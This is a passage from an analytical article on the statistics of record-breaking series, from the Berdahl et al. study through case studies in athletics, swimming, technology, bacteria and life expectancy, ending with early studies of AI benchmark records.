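The result depends on which trend the analyst removes. The square was an assumption, but fitting the power by maximum likelihood gives 2.7 and an r of 0.62, so the choice makes little difference here. A more flexible curve could fit each cluster as a temporary rise in the rate, and so remove real burstiness along with the trend. With seven waits, the data can support a trend with only about one adjustable number. To judge whether the remaining r is unusual, the analyst can simulate many series from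 the fitted trend and refit the curve to each one before calculating its r.

Trends also weaken the Lewis–Robinson test, because a real acceleration inflates r, and dividing by a larger r makes the acceleration harder to detect. Kvaløy and Lindqvist discuss an alternative r based on the differences between neighbouring waits, which a slow trend affects much less. In the example, this r is 0.80 and would raise LR to 2.43. They chose not to use it in their own examples because in simulations it was worse at keeping false alarms to the intended rate.

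### The record that still stands

The seven waits in the example don't include the current, unfinished one, which has lasted six months so far. Berdahl and colleagues left out unfinished waits when they fitted exponential distributions, because for many series they didn't know whether anyone was still keeping records.

Leaving out unfinished waits makes waits look shorter than they are. The end of the observation period is more likely to interrupt a long wait than a short one, so the completed waits include too few long ones. Kivelä and Porter (2014) show in *Estimating inter-event time distributions from finite observation periods in communication networks* that the chance of observing a whole wait falls linearly with its length. In a 48-month window, a 24-month wait is half as likely to be observed in full as a very short one. When they corrected for this in three sets of electronic messages,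 the estimated mean wait became 1.7 to 5.5 times as long.

Their correction uses the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It treats the unfinished wait as lasting at least six months. In the example, this raises the mean wait from 6 months to 7.1 and lowers r from 1.05 to 0.97. A simpler estimate by Kvaløy and Lindqvist, which also includes the unfinished wait, gives an r of 0.85. Both methods assume that all waits come from the same distribution, so a strong trend makes them less reliable.

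The unfinished wait has an even larger effect on the tests for acceleration. The eight record dates in the example stay the same, but the Laplace statistic depends on when the analyst looks:

| Month of the analysis | Time the current record has stood | Laplace statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 1 month | 2.69 | 0.004 |
| 48 | 6 months | 1.94 | 0.026 |
| 60 | 18 months | 0.63 | 0.26 |

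An analyst who ended the observation period at the last record would get 2.39 in all three cases and miss that a year and a half without a record had removed most of the evidence for acceleration. Analyses are also rarely timed at random, because people tend to ask whether records are accelerating just after several have fallen, when the statistic is at its highest.

The beginning of a series is less of a problem. According to Kvaløy and Lindqvist, leaving out an incomplete first wait loses some information but causes no bias. An analyst can therefore start measuring from the first record with a known date.

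### Several records on one day

Two records set on the same day have a wait of zero between them. Suppose the developer that set the last record in the example released a second, higher-scoring model that day. Counting both records raises r from 1.05 to 1.19, A from 0.16 to 0.24 and the Laplace statistic from 1.94 to 2.27. The series looks burstier and more accelerated only because one company released two models together.

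Merging same-day records and keeping the higher score avoids this, but it creates a much smaller bias in the other direction because no wait can then be shorter than a day. If each day independently has a probability p of a record, r in a long series is √(1 − p) instead of 1. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) gives r as 0.975 when p is 5 per cent. For a record every 50 days on average, r would be 0.99, which is close enough to 1 to ignore the bias. Rounding dates to the month creates a larger bias. With one record every six months on average and at most one in any month, r would be 0.91, and the series would look more regular than it was.

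## What did a comparison of 171 record series find?

Berdahl and colleagues compared 171 record series containing 5,278 records, an average of 31 per series. The fifteen authors were postdoctoral researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, and in May 2017 they gave themselves 72 hours to choose a topic, do the research and post a paper. According to the institute, they chose record-breaking from 13 proposed topics and had to change course early on, when they discovered how much others had already written about it. The deadline probably explains several gaps in the analysis.

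The series came from sport, games, technology and biology. The sports series included world records in Olympic events, horse racing and competitive hot-dog eating, and the games series included Minesweeper and cup stacking. The technology series covered computing power, the cost of gene sequencing, boat speeds, crop yields, the tallest buildings and the largest pumpkins. The biological series tracked the growth rate of *E. coli* bacteria in a long-running evolution experiment.

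The researchers kept only series with at least ten new records, which excluded any field where records soon stopped. Under the i.i.d. model, a series needs more than 12,000 attempts to produce ten records on average, so few series without real improvement could have qualified. The sample therefore can't show how common acceleration is among record series in general, and is better suited to showing how much they differ.

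### Differences between fields

Besides burstiness and the two kinds of acceleration, Berdahl and colleagues calculated an improvement rate, the average percentage by which each new record beat the last. Sport had the lowest rates, followed by games, bacteria and then technology. Their chart cuts off at 25 per cent per record, so it does not show how far ahead the fastest technologies were.

This ranking uses improvement per record, not per year, so it partly reflects how much people raise a record each time they break it. Armand Duplantis raised the men's pole vault record fifteen times between February 2020 and March 2026, each time by a single centimetre, or about 0.16 per cent. If he had cleared the final height in one jump, the improvement per record would have been fifteen times as large, even though he would have jumped no higher. The formula also slightly understates improvement in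 short series, because it spreads the total gain over the number of records, and ten records contain only nine improvements. If each record beat the last by 20 per cent, a series of ten would score 17.8 instead of 20.

Burstiness varied widely in both sport and technology. Co-author Daniel Larremore summarized the results more simply in an interview with Wright, in *Q&A*. He said records fall at a fairly constant rate in biology and technology but come in bursts in sport, often because of new techniques or equipment.

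The bacterial series were among the least bursty. The researchers attributed this to very large populations, in which improvements appeared regularly, and to the biologists' practice of measuring growth only after a fixed, large number of generations. The second reason may account for much of the result. Most of these series covered 10,000 generations with a measurement every 500, so they could contain at most 20 new records and could not show bursts shorter than 500 generations. To qualify for the study, a series needed new records in at least half of those measurements. Even if each measurement had an independent one-in-two chance of a record, the coefficient of variation, r, would be only about 0.71 in a long series, compared with 1 for a Poisson process.

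The findings on arrival acceleration are less clear. According to the paper's abstract, technology is the only field that tends to show acceleration in records. That is hard to reconcile with Larremore's fairly constant rate, and with the paper's own examples of gene sequencing and supercomputers, where arrival acceleration was close to zero. A few strongly accelerating technologies could explain the abstract's claim, but the researchers published no averages or counts by field that would show whether they do.

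They also did not test whether any of the accelerations was larger than chance would produce. As a rough guide, the Laplace test gives a p-value below 0.01 when the area between the curve and the diagonal reaches about 0.21 in a series of ten records, or about 0.12 in a series of 31.

### Tallest buildings and largest pumpkins

Two series, the tallest buildings and the largest pumpkins, stood out for both burstiness and acceleration. Berdahl and colleagues attribute this to a shift from small, infrequent improvements to large, frequent ones.

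The pumpkin series shows the change clearly. William Warnock, a Canadian grower, set a record of 403 pounds in 1904, and nobody beat it until 1976. Competitive growing then revived, and by 2016 the record had reached 2,625 pounds. It rose by an average of less than a pound a year from 1904 to 1976 and about 54 pounds a year from 1976 to 2016.

The wait was even longer for buildings. Lincoln Cathedral reached about 160 metres in 1311. Its spire collapsed in 1549, but no building exceeded the cathedral's original height until Ulm Minster was completed in 1890. Twelve more buildings have held the record since.

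A single long wait at the start greatly affects both measures. The table below uses dates from public lists of these records, in whole years, with at most one record per year. It stops at 2016 because the researchers did their work in 2017. They offered their data only on request, so their start dates may differ from those in the table.

| Series | Coefficient of variation, r | Arrival acceleration |
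|---|---|---|
| Largest pumpkins, 1900–2016 | 3.16 | 0.31 |
| Largest pumpkins, 1976–2016 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Tallest buildings, 1311–2010 | 2.70 | 0.36 |
| Tallest buildings, 1894–2010 | 1.01 | −0.03 |

Since 1976, pumpkin records have been more regular than a Poisson process, as expected for a crop that growers harvest and weigh once a year. The rate of new building height records has not increased since Philadelphia City Hall, the first record-holder of the skyscraper era. Most of the burstiness and acceleration in the longer series comes from the contrast between two eras. An analysis of whether records are speeding up now should start after the change, and including the earlier era would give a different answer.

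### Why sequencing costs accelerate in value but not in arrivals

Gene sequencing and supercomputing showed the opposite combination, with high value acceleration and almost no arrival acceleration. Berdahl and colleagues attribute this to steady exponential growth. Sequencing gets cheaper by a similar percentage every year, so each year brings a new record and the waits between records stay equal. A lower cost counts as a higher value here, and the absolute gains in value keep growing, as they do for any quantity that doubles on a fixed schedule.

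Suppose that the amount of DNA a laboratory can sequence for a dollar doubles every year. The dates of the records fall exactly on the diagonal, so arrival acceleration is zero, but the values lie far below the diagonal. Value acceleration is 0.23 after five years, 0.35 after ten and 0.40 after fifteen, although the doubling time never changes. A series in this study can therefore have a high value acceleration just because someone observed exponential growth for a long time.

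The near-zero arrival acceleration also needs careful interpretation, because publication schedules can limit how often records appear. If an organisation publishes a cost or a ranking once a year and every publication contains a record, the series has reached its maximum frequency. The technology could then improve twice as fast without changing the record dates, and the change could be seen only in the record values.

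### Simulated processes

To look for possible explanations of these patterns, Berdahl and colleagues described nine simple processes and plotted the range of results from eight of them alongside the real series. The i.i.d. model, with draws from an exponential distribution, matched almost none of the data, because many real series kept producing records or sped up. This mismatch is less informative than it looks, because the ten-record minimum had already excluded most series like those the model produces.

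Two of the processes, the linear drift model and its exponential, add steady progress. The exponential version suits technologies that improve by a constant percentage. Both set records on the same dates because they differ only in scale, but the exponential version can also reproduce the high value acceleration of supercomputers. Neither has a mechanism for a sudden change of pace like the one in pumpkin growing.

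A multiplicative random walk also trends upwards, but each result builds on the one before instead of on a fixed trend. Records can cluster strongly because a walk at its peak has a good chance of setting another record at the next step, but may take a long time to recover after a fall. Each new record restarts the process, so the waits between records are independent and don't tend to shrink. A random walk can therefore explain bursts of records, but would show strong arrival acceleration only by chance.

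For sports near their limits, the researchers borrowed a model that Filippo Radicchi developed from Olympic results. In this model, the gap between the current performance and a fixed limit follows a multiplicative random walk with a downward trend. New records can then keep coming at the same average rate while the improvements shrink, as in some speed-skating events. The model cannot produce a lasting acceleration in record values, because performances cannot pass the limit.

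The switchover process was built for cases like pumpkins and buildings. It begins with i.i.d. draws, and at some point the scale of the draws starts to grow exponentially. It tends to generate a few early records, a long wait and then a stream of new records. The model takes the switch as given, so it can describe a breakthrough but doesn't explain why it happened.

In another version, the scale grows steadily from the start. This is a case of growing variance, so records still become rarer per attempt.

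The last process represents individual competitors. Each member of a fixed-size population has a personal average, and the best performance of the day wins. At every step, newcomers replace a few members. An exceptional newcomer can set a burst of records before leaving. But newcomers come from the same distribution as those they replace, so the population doesn't improve in the long run and records eventually become rare.

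The chart shows whether a process *can* produce results like those of a real series, not how likely that process is to have generated the series. The size of each range depends on the settings the researchers tried. For Radicchi's model, they drew one range with the settings for the men's 400 metres and another with randomly chosen settings. If a series falls inside several ranges, the chart gives no reason to prefer one of those explanations over another.

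### Are the waiting times exponential?

The ninth process, which is not on the chart, was Yang's model of an exponentially growing population with constant average ability. It predicts exponentially distributed waits, and Berdahl and colleagues tested that prediction in all 171 series. For each series, they fitted an exponential distribution with the same mean as the observed waits. They then compared the whole observed distribution with the fitted one using the Anderson–Darling test, which gives extra weight to very short and very long waits.

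About 35 per cent of the series, or roughly 60, departed from an exponential distribution with a p-value below 0.01. If all the waits had been exponential, a correctly calibrated test would have rejected the exponential for only about two series. The true share of departures may be higher than 35 per cent, because a curve fits the data used to estimate it more closely than it would fit new data, and the researchers do not mention correcting for this.

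The rejections don't show what kind of departure occurred, and a contest held only once a year could be enough to cause a rejection. The test also doesn't account for the order of the waits, so a series whose waits shrink steadily gets the same p-value as one with the same waits in random order.

The test did not rule out an exponential distribution for the other two-thirds, but this is weak evidence for one in the shorter series. For example, all but one of the bacteria series passed the test, even though their waits were less bursty than exponential waits normally are. This is most likely because each series had too few waits for the test to detect the difference. The series that failed covered 2,000 generations, with measurements every 100.

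Where the distribution fit, the researchers used it to estimate how fast the population would have to grow to explain the records. The highest rate was 0.8 per cent, which they considered small. They concluded that population growth contributed to the records but that other factors must have contributed too.

The paper does not state the unit of time for that 0.8 per cent. The fitted rate is one divided by the mean wait, so 0.8 per cent corresponds to a mean wait of 125 units. Those units cannot be years, because records in many of the series fell every few years or faster. The men's 100-metre record, for example, fell every year from 2005 to 2009. For sport and technology the unit is presumably the day, and a population growing by 0.8 per cent a day would become about eighteen times larger in a year. Even a record every two years on average would require the number of competitors to grow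 by about 65 per cent a year. Such growth is implausibly fast, so the conclusion that something besides population growth was at work still holds, though for the opposite reason to the paper's.

### What a marathon record hides

A list of records leaves out everyone who came close. To see what information this loses, Berdahl and colleagues collected the times of the first 100 men and first 100 women in each year's New York, Boston, Chicago, London and Berlin marathons.

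New York's course record fell by 15 per cent in its first five years and by only another 5 per cent over the next 40. The record alone does not show how much the times of the top 100 runners changed. They improved quickly at first and drew close together in the early 1980s, but after 1983 the average time rose again and the spread widened as most of the group fell further behind the winners.

The researchers then tested whether a race's top-100 times still came from the same distribution every year. They compared each pair of years with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. The earliest years differed from the later ones, while many later years were statistically indistinguishable from each other. Berlin seemed to have three phases: a changeable one before 1984, a stable one from 1984 to 1993, and another stable one, with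 a few unusual years, from 1998. The pattern was less clear in Chicago and Boston. Weather also makes years differ, so correcting for it would probably have made them look more alike.

They inferred from this that a process with an unchanging distribution describes modern marathon running well. The evidence for that is limited. With 100 runners in each year, the two cumulative distributions must differ by about 23 percentage points to reach the 0.01 limit. The test is also more sensitive to changes in the middle of the group than among the few runners at the front, who set the records.

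The apparent stability soon ended at the top of the sport, though the distribution of past results had showed no sign of the change. *Effect of Advanced Shoe Technology on the Evolution of Road Race Times* (Bermon, Garrandes and colleagues, 2021) found that the season's best times of elite road runners fell significantly from 2017, when shoes with stiff plates and thick, light foam arrived. The postdocs had wondered whether attempts to run a marathon in under two hours would bring such a shift. Sabastian Sawe ran one in 1:59:30 in London on 26 April 2026, as Delayed Gratification's *A matter of time* reports.

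### Repeat record-breakers

Most models of records treat every attempt as a new draw and ignore repeat competitors. In the marathon data, 14.5 per cent of the top 100 men and 13.5 per cent of the top 100 women had also finished in the top 100 the year before. Gillian Horovitz did so in 20 of the races and Meb Keflezighi in 15. The Kentucky Derby comes closer to the models' assumption because all of its horses are new each year.

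The women's pole vault departs much further from it. Berdahl and colleagues found that four athletes set 48 of its 55 records, with at least ten each. They were Daniela Bártová, Emma George, Stacy Dragila and Yelena Isinbayeva, who dominated the event one after another. Bártová set all ten of her records between May and September 1995. The women's hammer throw and the men's 200-metre butterfly showed similar patterns.

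When one athlete sets so many records, the dates depend on when her career peaks, how often she competes and how far she raises the bar each time. An athlete who is well ahead of the old record can also split one improvement into several records by raising it a centimetre at a time. Fifty-five records then contain much less information than fifty-five independent ones would, and a test that treats the waits between them as independent will understate the uncertainty.

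The same series shows how much the postdocs' calculations missed by leaving out the current record's unfinished wait. The 55 records were set over about 17 years, an average of about 117 days apart. Isinbayeva set the last in August 2009, and it had stood for nearly eight years when the postdocs began their study, about 24 times the average completed wait.

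## What makes records speed up or cluster in sport, technology and biology?

Berdahl and colleagues rarely had the evidence to explain why records sped up or clustered in any one of their 171 series. Researchers who studied single fields in more depth found causes as different as chance, drugs, a type of swimsuit and new competitors. For life expectancy, whether records accelerated depended on which data the researchers chose.

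### Chance, drugs and new competitors in athletics

Gembris, Taylor and Suter (2002) applied their test for constant ability to the best men's results in 22 events at the German championships from 1973 to 1996. From the mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of the annual bests up to 1984, they predicted the best result of the next twelve years. If annual bests follow an unchanging normal distribution, the expected best of twelve is:

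predicted best = μ + 1.63σ

For running times, 1.63σ is subtracted instead. Chance alone makes the actual best vary around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.55σ.

In the 100 metres, the mean annual best was 10.35 seconds and σ was 0.12, so the formula predicts a best of 10.15. The actual best of 10.16 was much faster than the earlier average but is not evidence that German sprinters had improved. In the 110-metre hurdles, the predicted best was 13.58 seconds and the actual best was 13.05, almost five standard deviations faster.

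Only four of the 22 events clearly beat their predictions. In a longer analysis, *Evolution of Athletic Records*, Gembris, Taylor and Suter (2007) list these as the hurdles, the 20 km and 50 km walks, and the discus. The discus is doubtful because it no longer stands out once they allow for a linear trend in the earlier period. Their ranges also ignore the uncertainty in estimating μ and σ from only twelve results. Including it would widen the ranges by about 30 per cent, which would also put the discus result within two standard deviations of its prediction.

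Some of the other 18 events may also have improved. When Gembris and colleagues compared the average annual bests of the two periods, ten events had improved significantly at the 0.1 level. A single best result depends so much on luck that a test based on it can easily miss a modest improvement. The researchers also excluded the years before 1973 because trends affected them too strongly, so their results describe a period with unusually weak trends.

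Judging by the winners, German reunification in 1990, in the middle of the second period, may explain three of the four exceptions. Former East German athletes dominated both walking events at the championships that followed, and the leading discus thrower, Lars Riedel, was also from the former East Germany. The national results improved partly because strong athletes joined the competition, which can happen even if no athlete gets better.

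The same method found more change in the world's annual bests. With the 1980s as the reference period, 11 of 19 events in the 1990s fell more than two standard deviations from their predictions. Nine were better than predicted, and two, the discus and the hammer, were worse. In the 10,000 metres, for example, the prediction converts to about 27:11, and the actual best was 26:23.

Drugs could explain why records sped up in some events and slowed in others. Wergen points out that long-distance records improved drastically after athletes began using erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that increases the number of red blood cells, and that throwing records almost stopped once urine tests could detect anabolic drugs. More runners from developing countries also entered international athletics, which could explain part of the improvement in distance running, although Yang's Olympic estimate suggests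 that population growth alone has a small effect. Extra entrants can't explain why the throws got worse. But the evidence for drugs is mainly the timing of these changes, and nobody can observe what the results would have been in the 1990s without the drugs.

### The swimsuit records of 2008 and 2009

Swimmers set more than 108 world records in 2008 and 147 in 2009, or about one every three days, according to SwimSwam's *Rest In Peace, Polyurethane swim suits. We bid thee adieu* (2010). They set 43 of them at the 2009 world championships in Rome. Then the records almost stopped. The next one in a 50-metre pool came in July 2011, when Ryan Lochte broke the 200-metre individual medley record.

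The main suspected cause was a new kind of full-body swimsuit. In 2008 manufacturers began adding panels of polyurethane, a plastic that reduces drag, and in 2009 they introduced suits made entirely of it. These also trapped air, which helped swimmers float. Full-body suits without polyurethane had appeared around 2000.

*The phenotypic expansion and its boundaries* (2014) measured the gains using 6,790 performances by the ten best swimmers in each of 34 events from 1990 to 2009. In *Influence of full body swimsuits on competitive performance* (2012), a second group, Foster, James and Haake, used the 25 best times of each year since 1948 and fitted a sudden step at each change of suit.

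| Year of the new suits | Average gain, men (per cent) | Average gain, women (per cent) | Men's freestyle, estimate by Foster and colleagues (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.9 to 1.4 |
| 2008 | 1.16 | 0.97 | 1.5 to 3.5 |
| 2009 | 0.68 | 0.27 | up to 5.5 |

The estimates differ partly because the last column covers only freestyle, where the sprints gained most. Foster and colleagues also measured an index of performance instead of times, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

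Gains of around 1 per cent could cause hundreds of records because new records usually beat old ones by small margins. *Ranking, and other Properties, of Elite Swimmers using Extreme Value Theory* (Spearing, Tawn and colleagues, 2019) estimated that the next record in an event would typically beat the old one by only 0.5 to 0.9 per cent. A suit that made everyone 1 per cent faster would therefore bring many swimmers within reach of a record at once, in almost every event. Losing that advantage would also explain the quiet period afterwards, because swimmers in ordinary suits had to make up the 1 per cent before they could set new records.

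*Performance evolution in Olympic swimming over the last 100 years* notes that the improvement in 2008 also coincided with better starting blocks, better pools and more sophisticated analysis of underwater technique. It would be hard to separate the effect of the suits from these other causes using the increase alone. But the sport's governing body, FINA, banned the suits from 1 January 2010, and records became rare immediately after the ban, even though swimmers kept the better pools and the new knowledge. Engineering Sport's *swimsuit ban will affect world record progression* (2011) points out that a rule change across a whole sport gives a good idea of how much a technology contributed.

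Spearing and colleagues used this change to estimate what the record-holders would have swum without the suits. They modelled how often top times occurred in 34 events between 2001 and 2018, with a general trend and separate effects for 2008 and 2009. They then replaced each suit time with one that would have been equally rare in an ordinary suit. César Cielo's 50-metre freestyle record of 20.91 seconds became 21.18, slower than the 21.11 Ben Proud swam in an ordinary suit in 2018. Of the ten suit-era records still standing when they wrote, only two would still be records after the adjustment.

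These adjusted times are approximate because the model assumes that every swimmer wore the newest suit, but Michael Phelps set his 2009 butterfly records in a suit from 2008. Over the twelve years or so after 2009, swimmers set 69 individual records in 50-metre pools, and only nine records from 2008 and 2009 remained, according to SwimSwam's *how world records have been distributed between men women since 2010*.

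### How close are the limits?

A physical limit can slow the growth of record values, but estimates of that limit vary widely. For the men's 100 metres, Einmahl and He (2025), in *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, put it at 9.56 seconds, 0.02 seconds below Usain Bolt's world record. Radicchi (2012), in *Universality, limits and predictability of gold-medal performances at the Olympic Games*, put it at 8.28 seconds.

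Einmahl and He used 25,244 100-metre times run by 5,618 men from 1991 to 2023, with up to five annual bests per athlete. They estimated the fastest possible time from how quickly times become rarer towards the fast end of the distribution. For men, the 95 per cent lower bound on that limit is 9.49 seconds. For women, the estimated limit is 10.34 seconds and the lower bound is 10.20, compared with Florence Griffith Joyner's record of 10.49. The limits for both men and women apply to present conditions, so they do not rule out faster times with new shoes, tracks or training methods.

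Radicchi used only the winning times from 26 Olympic Games. In this model, which Berdahl and colleagues borrowed, each winner closes a random fraction of the gap to an unknown limit. Radicchi tried different limits and chose the one for which those fractions best fit a normal distribution. The estimated limit depends heavily on which results are included. Adding silver and bronze medallists changes it to 8.80 seconds, and removing the Games before 1928 leaves the method without a clear best estimate.

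Even so, the model predicted a winning time of 9.63 seconds for London in 2012, and Bolt won in exactly that time. The forecast had a standard deviation of 0.13 seconds, so the exact match was lucky. It is also weak evidence about the limit, because models with limits of 8.28 and 9.3 seconds can make similar predictions over four years.

Estimated limits depend on the model's assumptions even with thousands of observations. For the men's 100-metre breaststroke, Spearing and colleagues estimate a limit of 53.81 seconds, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of only 53.60 to 53.97. But their model assumes the same limit with and without the banned suits. That is a strong assumption because the suits made swimmers measurably faster, and the narrow interval does not account for the possibility that it is wrong.

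### Steady technological progress or a change of era?

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) found in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* that information technology had grown faster than exponentially. They analysed six series covering data storage, bandwidth and computing speed, five of which began in the nineteenth century. In all six, they could reject exponential growth with a constant doubling time but not superexponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps falling, producing value acceleration even on a logarithmic scale.

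A series can look superexponential without accelerating smoothly. Suppose a technology's performance doubles every ten years for half a century, then a new device arrives and it doubles every two years for the next half century. Growth is exponential in each era, but a superexponential curve fits the whole century much better than a single exponential does. Such changes are plausible in computing, which moved from mechanical calculators to vacuum tubes and then to transistors. A smooth superexponential curve suggests that doubling times will keep falling, but a past change of era gives no reason to expect another one soon. Nagy and colleagues could not reject the smooth curve, but that result doesn't show which explanation is correct.

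Some economists, following Joseph Schumpeter, argued that basic innovations come in clusters that drive long waves of economic growth. Silverberg and Verspagen tested this idea in *Breaking the waves* (2003), using a yearly count of basic innovations combined from earlier lists. To avoid mistaking a rising rate for clustering, they used Poisson regression, which let the average number of innovations change over time. They then checked whether the remaining variation was larger than a Poisson process would produce.

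Silverberg and Verspagen defined clustering in several ways, and the data supported only the weakest definition, overdispersion. In a Poisson process that averages two innovations a year, the variance of the yearly counts is also two. Overdispersion means that the variance is larger, so the counts differ more from year to year than they would by chance. Years with many innovations don't have to recur at regular intervals, or even be next to one another. They concluded that supporters of the long-wave theory had read too much into the statistical evidence. The lists of innovations also depend on historians' judgements about which innovations were basic and when each one began, and those judgements could create some of the extra variation.

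### Steps and slowing gains in bacteria

Evolution produces records too. As Krug explains, a mutation that spreads through a population must in some sense outperform everything before it. Researchers can watch this happen in Richard Lenski's experiment with *E. coli*, which he began in 1988 with twelve populations from the same ancestor. Every day, researchers move 1 per cent of each population into fresh food, where the bacteria go through between six and seven generations. They measure fitness by growing evolved bacteria in competition with the ancestor. A fitness of 1.2 means the evolved bacteria grow 20 per cent faster.

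Lenski and Travisano (1994) measured one population every 100 generations for its first 2,000 generations and found that its fitness rose in steps. Steps like these can occur without bursts of mutations. Suppose one cell in a population of five million acquires a mutation that makes it grow 10 per cent faster. Its descendants need about 155 generations to reach 1 per cent of the population, but only about another 130 to go from 1 to 99 per cent. Average fitness therefore hardly changes at first and then jumps, although the mutant's advantage is the same throughout.

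Over longer periods, the gains slow down. In the first 10,000 generations, Lenski and Travisano saw rapid improvement early on and almost none in the last 5,000. It looked as if fitness was approaching a limit. But Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013) followed the populations to 50,000 generations and found that fitness was still rising. A power law without any upper limit described the data better than a curve that levels off:

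fitness after t generations = (1 + bt)^a

With the round values a = 0.1 and b = 0.005, which roughly reproduce the experiment's averages, fitness reaches 1.27 after 2,000 generations, 1.48 after 10,000 and 1.74 after 50,000. The gain in the last 40,000 generations is about the same as in the first 2,000. In a shorter experiment, researchers could easily mistake such slow progress for a plateau. Wiser and colleagues also fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, and the power law predicted the later results better.

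They explained the slowdown with two mechanisms. Beneficial mutations tend to help less in bacteria that are already fit, and they compete with one another because these bacteria don't exchange genes. Random draws from an unchanging distribution would also slow progress, so the slowdown alone can't show which mechanism is responsible.

### Life expectancy and the choice of data

The highest national life expectancy is probably the closest parallel to the best score among competing AI labs, because the lead has passed between countries several times. In *Broken limits to life expectancy* (2002), Oeppen and Vaupel plotted the highest female life expectancy in any country for each year from 1840 to 2000. It rose from about 45 years in Sweden to almost 85 in Japan. A straight line rising by 0.243 years (almost three months) per year fitted the data extremely well (R² = 0.992), so the pace seemed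 to stay the same for 160 years despite the changes in leader.

In *The segmented trend line of highest life expectancies* (2009), Vallin and Meslé extended the series back to 1750 and removed data they considered unreliable or unrepresentative. They found several straight segments instead of a single line. The highest female life expectancy hardly rose before about 1790, then rose by about 0.12 years per year until the mid-1880s, 0.32 until 1960 and 0.23 after that. They linked the faster rise from the 1880s to the control of infectious diseases after Louis Pasteur's discoveries, and the later gains to progress against heart disease.

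One disputed set of figures came from New Zealand, whose non-Māori women had the highest life expectancy in Oeppen and Vaupel's data for several decades before the Second World War. These figures left out the Māori, who had much higher mortality, so they didn't represent a whole national population. They also raised the frontier in the late nineteenth century, where Vallin and Meslé found a bend. Oeppen and Vaupel's line passes through about 56 years in 1886, but without New Zealand the highest figures were closer to 51. Including New Zealand removed most of the bend and made the series look straight.

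The start date also mattered. Extending Oeppen and Vaupel's line back to 1750 gives a life expectancy of about 23 years, far below the actual figures for countries such as Sweden. The rise must have been slower at some point before 1840, but a series that begins in 1840 cannot show this.

The high R² doesn't settle the disagreement. If life expectancy had followed Vallin and Meslé's three slopes exactly from 1840 to 2000, a single straight line would still have an R² of about 0.986. Almost any series that rises steadily for 160 years fits a straight line this well, even if its pace more than doubles.

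With the same rounded slopes, the value-acceleration measure from Berdahl and colleagues changes sign depending on the first year:

| First year of the series, ending in 2005 | Value acceleration |
|---|---|
| 1790 | 0.08 |
| 1840 | 0.05 |
| 1885 | −0.04 |
| 1960 | 0.00 |

An analyst who starts in 1790 finds an acceleration, one who starts in 1885 finds a slowdown, and one who starts in 1960 finds steady progress. All three describe the same segments correctly. Anyone who claims that the frontier is accelerating therefore needs a reason for the start date other than the result, and a rule for who counts as a competitor.

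### Attributing a burst to a cause

The swimming records have the best-established cause, the suits, because FINA banned them. Several things could explain the initial jump in performance, but only the suits disappeared on the day the ban began. No cause is as clear in athletics, where drug use and testing changed gradually and athletes kept their drug use secret. Researchers therefore have to rely on rough matches between the dates of those changes and changes in the records. The German walking results show that a list of names can help distinguish improvement by existing athletes from the arrival of new ones.

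The food in Lenski's *E. coli* experiment had always contained citrate, which the bacteria normally can't use when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population began to feed on it and grew much larger. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) restarted this population from frozen samples of different ages to find out whether the change had been a single lucky mutation. Bacteria from later generations evolved the ability again, but those from early generations did not. Earlier mutations had evidently made the breakthrough possible without producing a visible burst of their own.

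Such experiments are rare in technology, where the possible causes of progress often grow together. Under the general form of Moore's law, costs fall by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, they fall by a constant percentage each time total production doubles, as producers learn from experience. If total production grows exponentially, it doubles at regular intervals, and the two laws predict the same costs. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) found that the two laws performed almost equally well on real data for this reason. More years of the same smooth growth would not show whether experience was driving the progress. Researchers would need a case in which production suddenly rose or fell for an unrelated reason, such as a wartime order, to see whether costs followed.

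## What did the first record studies of AI benchmarks find?

The first large studies of AI records drew on Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark results from machine learning papers. They found that records on a single benchmark usually rose in smaller and smaller steps, with an occasional large jump. None established that records were accelerating, although one noted faster growth in its most recent years. Almost all of their data come from before September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, so the studies mostly describe records set before the period now in dispute.

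### Speedrunning as a testing ground

Speedrunners compete to finish a computer game as fast as possible. Players agree on sets of rules for each game, and each set is a separate category with its own world record. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, began with speedruns because AI benchmarks had too few records to develop a forecasting model. Among the 100 most popular games on the main speedrunning website, they found 25 categories with at least 50 records each, with 1,731 records in total.

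The improvements shrank as the records accumulated, and a power law described the pattern well:

ln(old record / new record) = e^α × t^β × a random factor

Here t is the old record's place in the series, and β is negative, so later improvements tend to be smaller. In the model, each category has its own α and β, which vary around a common average, so data from other categories help to estimate the values for a category with few records. With the average values for the first 50 records, the first improvement typically cuts the time by 8 per cent, the tenth by about 1 per cent and the fortieth by about 0.3 per cent.

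To test the model, Erdil and Sevilla fitted it to the first ten records in each category, forecast the size of the 1,481 later improvements, and compared the results with a forecast of no change. The model's average absolute error was 0.59 per cent, against 0.77 per cent for the no-change forecast. On a measure that gives large misses extra weight, the error fell only from 3.33 to 3.20 per cent, because a few huge improvements dominated the total and none of the models predicted them. The gain was small but consistent across the data, with a p-value below 0.00001.

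Erdil and Sevilla also combined the power law with a simple model of when records fall. This reduced the error of forecasts eight weeks ahead from 3.99 to 3.17 per cent. The improvement isn't evidence against acceleration, because they had assumed that waits between records don't keep shrinking. Whenever the fitted trend pointed to ever shorter waits, they drew future waits at random from past ones instead. The model also has no mechanism for a lasting change of pace. A few speedruns switched abruptly from slow to fast progress, but there were too few such cases to test an explanation.

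### Forecasting the next AI record

Erdil and Sevilla collected results that Papers with Code had listed up to November 2021. They found 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks, an average of fewer than four per benchmark, and no benchmark had more than 13.

They measured each improvement in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of failures to successes. On this scale, a fall in the error rate from 2 to 1 per cent counts about as much as a fall from 50 to 33 per cent. The fitted β was −0.57, so improvements shrank more slowly than in speedrunning. A typical first improvement would lower a 20 per cent error rate to 16.8 per cent. If the error rate were still 20 per cent after nine improvements, a typical tenth would lower it only to 19.1 per cent.

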